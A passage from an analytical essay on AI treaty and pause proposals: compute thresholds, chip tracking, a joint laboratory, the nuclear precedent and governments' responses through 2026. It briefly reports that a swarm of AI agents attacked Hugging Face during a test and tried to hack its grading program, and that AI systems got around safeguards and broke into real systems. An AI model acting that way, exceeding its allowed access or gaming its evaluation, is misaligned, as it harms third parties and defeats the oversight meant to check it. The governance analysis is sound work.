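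| Draft | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | Not specified separately | 10²³ outside the joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10²⁵ for everyone |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025 edition) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Safety institutes decide | No fixed number; a failed audit triggers a pause |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10²² | 10²⁴ |

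The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti and two others, and its ban starts at 40 times the absolute limit in TAISC. The letter's organisers had expected thresholds to fall. The threshold probably rose because companies had already passed the old limits, and it is hard to ban models that millions of people use.

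### Could inspectors find the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten examined the enforcement measures in eight proposals. They expect inspectors to be able to enforce the rules at declared facilities, since inspectors can cut the power in the worst case. New chips also look controllable because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

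Hidden chips that already exist are much harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. But 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and 10,000 can do it in three days. A treaty with a threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have to rely on sales records, informants and spies to find many of the sites that could reach it.

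Sales records would help a good deal. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. The 10,000-chip limit is based on a single open-source project, and intelligence agencies may do better. If states tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. There were far fewer chips to find in 2023, which supports the campaigners' case for acting then.

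### Does training compute measure the danger?

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that reasoning models become more capable when they run for longer, without extra training. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters.

Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter, and that no better measure is available before training starts. This is a good reason to use compute in a treaty, but not to rely on it alone for long. The parties to the compute-cap treaty would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 between annual meetings. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Barnett thinks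 that holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research too.

States could try to enforce those limits by keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them. Barnett notes that this works far less well once AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Would a joint laboratory make things worse?

If only one laboratory could train the most powerful models, whoever controlled it would have great power. The laboratory might also speed up progress by bringing together the best scientists and the most chips. A further problem, which Barnett's work suggests, is that no state can prove to the others that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few. If the laboratory's members fell out, each might suspect the others of keeping a copy.

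The main argument for a laboratory is that it could attract states that would not sign a pure ban and technical experts who would not join an inspectorate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other cooperation fails, because the first country to deploy superintelligence would be more likely to know how to control it.

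That argument supports sharing safety research, but not an exemption for training the most powerful models. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty drops the exemption, which seems the better design, though safety researchers would then have weaker models to study.

### The nuclear precedent and the danger of a weak treaty

Critics of an IAEA for AI say that governments don't agree on the risk, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies to the first objection that the AI summits and Bengio's scientific reports may produce agreement over time. The second objection applies less to chips, which are physical and which few companies can make. But a trained model is a file, and Barnett estimates the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

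On the third point, the same paper notes that 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the IAEA. That shows the agency is widely accepted, but not that it can stop a determined government. North Korea left it in 1994 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also cautions that enforcement becomes difficult when tensions between states are high. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that many scholars would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one.

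The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for a CERN for AI with a monopoly on advanced research. In 1946 the US proposed that an international authority own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had the more modest job of inspecting nuclear activities and promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Rendall and colleagues expect such a monopoly in AI to face some of the same obstacles as the 1946 proposal.

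The organisers worried that a weak early treaty could block a strong one. That did not happen with the IAEA. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states greatly extended them later. By contrast, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed since 1975 to add a verification system. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend planning for later strengthening with a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols afterwards.

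AI also leaves less time for a treaty to grow stronger. Barnett thinks a state's refusal to admit inspectors can be reversed, but that widespread hidden hardware would be hard to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible. On this view, a treaty that only tracked chips would be weak but would keep a strong one possible, while a treaty of general promises could take up the years when chips were still easy to track.

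## What became of the demands?

By early December 2026, governments had not negotiated the kind of treaty the AI Treaty letter asked for. Web pages that announce a ratified "Global AI Safety Treaty" are fabricated. The six-month pause did not happen either. But in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and about twenty governments asked the UN's members to explore something like an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

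### The treaty

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They also agreed to support a research network and to meet again. The Bletchley Declaration set no compute limits, required no inspections, and did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty.

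There is no sign that governments set up the working group the letter's organisers had wanted. Bletchley led instead to more summits and to an international scientific report chaired by Bengio. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit that each company would set for itself. In Paris in February 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign even a non-binding statement.

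There is a binding treaty on AI, but it's a different kind of agreement, meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The US, the UK and the EU signed on the first day. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and each state can choose how to deal with risks from other companies. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence.

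The convention also exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use. This exemption covers nearly all training, which the AI Treaty letter proposed to limit. States must consider whether to ban particular uses of AI, but a company could train a model of any size without causing a breach.

Compute thresholds had more success in domestic law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and since August 2025 its developer has had to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order, issued on the day of the treaty letter's press release, required companies to report training runs above the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These thresholds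 all trigger duties rather than limit how much compute developers can use. They are closer to what Bengio asked for in the press release than to the cap in the letter, though they require much less than a demonstration that a model is safe.

Nobody has built the "CERN for AI Safety". In late 2025 the European Commission launched RAISE, a virtual institute that pools money and computing power for scientists, and officials compared it to CERN. But RAISE is meant to help researchers use AI, and it doesn't restrict what anyone else trains.

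### The pause

None of the leading laboratories stopped for six months in 2023. In April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept developing other things on top of GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released it in December. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since "gone back and forth" on the value of slowing down alone.

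The idea of slowing down returned in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, which they thought the world lacked, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

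Amodei went further on the weekend of 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

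He proposed three steps, not necessarily in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
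3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out several levels of agreement he described for the third step. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War caps on missiles.

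| | Pause letter (2023) | Amodei's plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Keep training, but take longer to align, safeguard and check models |
| Duration | At least six months | No fixed term; an extra year or two would help greatly |
| Who starts | All key actors together | Anthropic alone for the first step |
| Verification | Required, but no method given | Evaluators inside each company |
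| Governments | Impose a moratorium if laboratories don't act quickly | Require evaluators, support coordination among companies, negotiate with rivals |

The speed limit also differs from the AI Treaty letter's falling compute thresholds, which were meant to hold capabilities roughly level. A speed limit lets capabilities keep rising, only more slowly. This should make it easier for companies and governments to accept, but it would probably be harder to verify between rival states, because inspectors from outside a company can count chips much more easily than they can see the pace of research.

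Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Such statements were easy to make, though, and Berkowitz noted that Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centres. The best evidence that a company would make some sacrifice came in August, when OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

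Critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A slowdown does tend to help whoever is ahead. But Amodei also wanted governments to require outside evaluators, and Anthropic's policy chief called for a law that could block unsafe models, including the company's own. Karpf's question about self-regulation is better than the accusation about motive, because a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again.

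The White House mostly left the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

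By November, Amodei wanted more than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a US law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and it would slow progress across the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed it could be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts the second reason more than he argues for it. Safety is also where Amodei really disagrees with PauseAI, which wants training to stop until people know how to make such systems safe.

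### International oversight

Two campaigns in 2025 revived the demand for international limits, and neither used compute thresholds. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. PauseAI had demanded a similar ban two years earlier. This time Hinton signed, along with more than 100,000 others, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

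Governments came closest to these demands in the week of 21 September 2026. On the Monday, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

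This is the closest governments have come to the AI Treaty letter's compliance commission, but it is much weaker. The leaders only asked others to explore an institution. It would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, whereas the treaty letter's thresholds were meant to prevent the model from being trained. Unlike compute thresholds, capability thresholds also can't be applied until a model has been tested.

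Reports differ on how many countries took part. Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, put the number at 22 in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The list at launch did not include the UK, France, or the two countries whose participation matters most, the US and China.

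On the Tuesday, António Guterres used his farewell address as UN secretary-general to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On the Wednesday, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Aguirre, whose organization had published the pause letter, welcomed such calls but now wanted every country to act at once by introducing licensing and liability and halting the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.

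Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After a three-day summit in Washington that ended the same week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the leaders' next meeting, the governments had still not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an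 alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it resembles a red line. But it has no means of enforcement, so it falls well short of what the red lines campaign wanted by the end of the year.

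A smaller group of countries met in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments, including those of the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the developers promised to have mechanisms to shut models down, including during training. A company that can interrupt training could also comply with a pause. But the signatories did not create an inspectorate or a joint laboratory. On incident reporting, they saw value in strengthening existing arrangements, but went no further towards a new one than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Google, Meta and Musk's company did not sign.

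### Did the 2023 campaigns make a difference?

There is some direct evidence that the campaigns reached politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, and three years later she signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. By the end of 2025, ControlAI, where Bilge and Leahy went to work, had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. This shows that politicians were listening, but it does not show that the campaigns changed what they did.

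The arguments made in 2026 also resemble earlier ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the employees' statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Tegmark had said the same about companies in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse, as PauseAI had. I am cautious about treating these similarities as evidence of influence, because anyone who works for a company in a race can discover the problem independently.

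The incidents of 2026 explain the timing much better than the campaigns do. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was a campaign. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the broader shift in opinion to the Hugging Face attack, to evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could aid bioweapons, and to the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience of AI. The leaders who signed the September declaration also cited AI systems that had got around safeguards and broken into real systems. The declaration came within months of the attack, after three years of letters had not produced one.

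But incidents can't be the whole explanation. The employees did not mention the Hugging Face attack in their July statement, which was about automated research. And without years of warnings about loss of control, politicians might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure at one company. It seems likely that the incidents determined when leaders acted, while earlier warnings, including the campaigns', had some effect on what they thought the problem was. It is unknown how much of that effect came from the campaigns rather than from researchers who would have spoken out anyway.

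Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing to do technical research, but a poor one to starting on a treaty, because diplomats and engineers could have worked on verification without any dangerous models to study. In July 2026, almost three years after the treaty letter asked governments to start work on a blueprint, Amodei signed a statement that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down.

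Austin Chen, the Manifund reviewer, had predicted that the treaty letter would have "~nil" impact unless Bilge worked with other people in AI governance. Bilge did find allies, above all Bengio, so the prediction was never properly tested. The letter's visible impact has still been small. Amodei linked to the pause letter in his essay, though only to disagree with it. The Paris Declaration listed the efforts it built on, from the Seoul commitments to the September declaration, but did not include the treaty letter. The letter may have had indirect influence through people such as Bengio and Bilge, but they had plenty of other ways to make the same case.

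People who thought a treaty between the US and China unlikely have been right so far, but this is weak evidence of how good their forecasts were. Suppose one forecaster had given a 5% chance of a treaty by the end of 2026 and another had given 20%. If there is no treaty by then, that outcome was only 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Samotsvety's conditional forecasts could have been more informative, but nobody can score them while they remain unpublished.

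The response to the Hugging Face attack is a better test of the case for expecting a treaty eventually, which was that a frightening event might bring Washington and Beijing together. The attack did frighten people, and the two governments responded with a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue. Perhaps only a much worse incident would get them to accept limits on training. By then, if Barnett is right about hidden hardware and algorithmic progress, those limits might be much harder to enforce.
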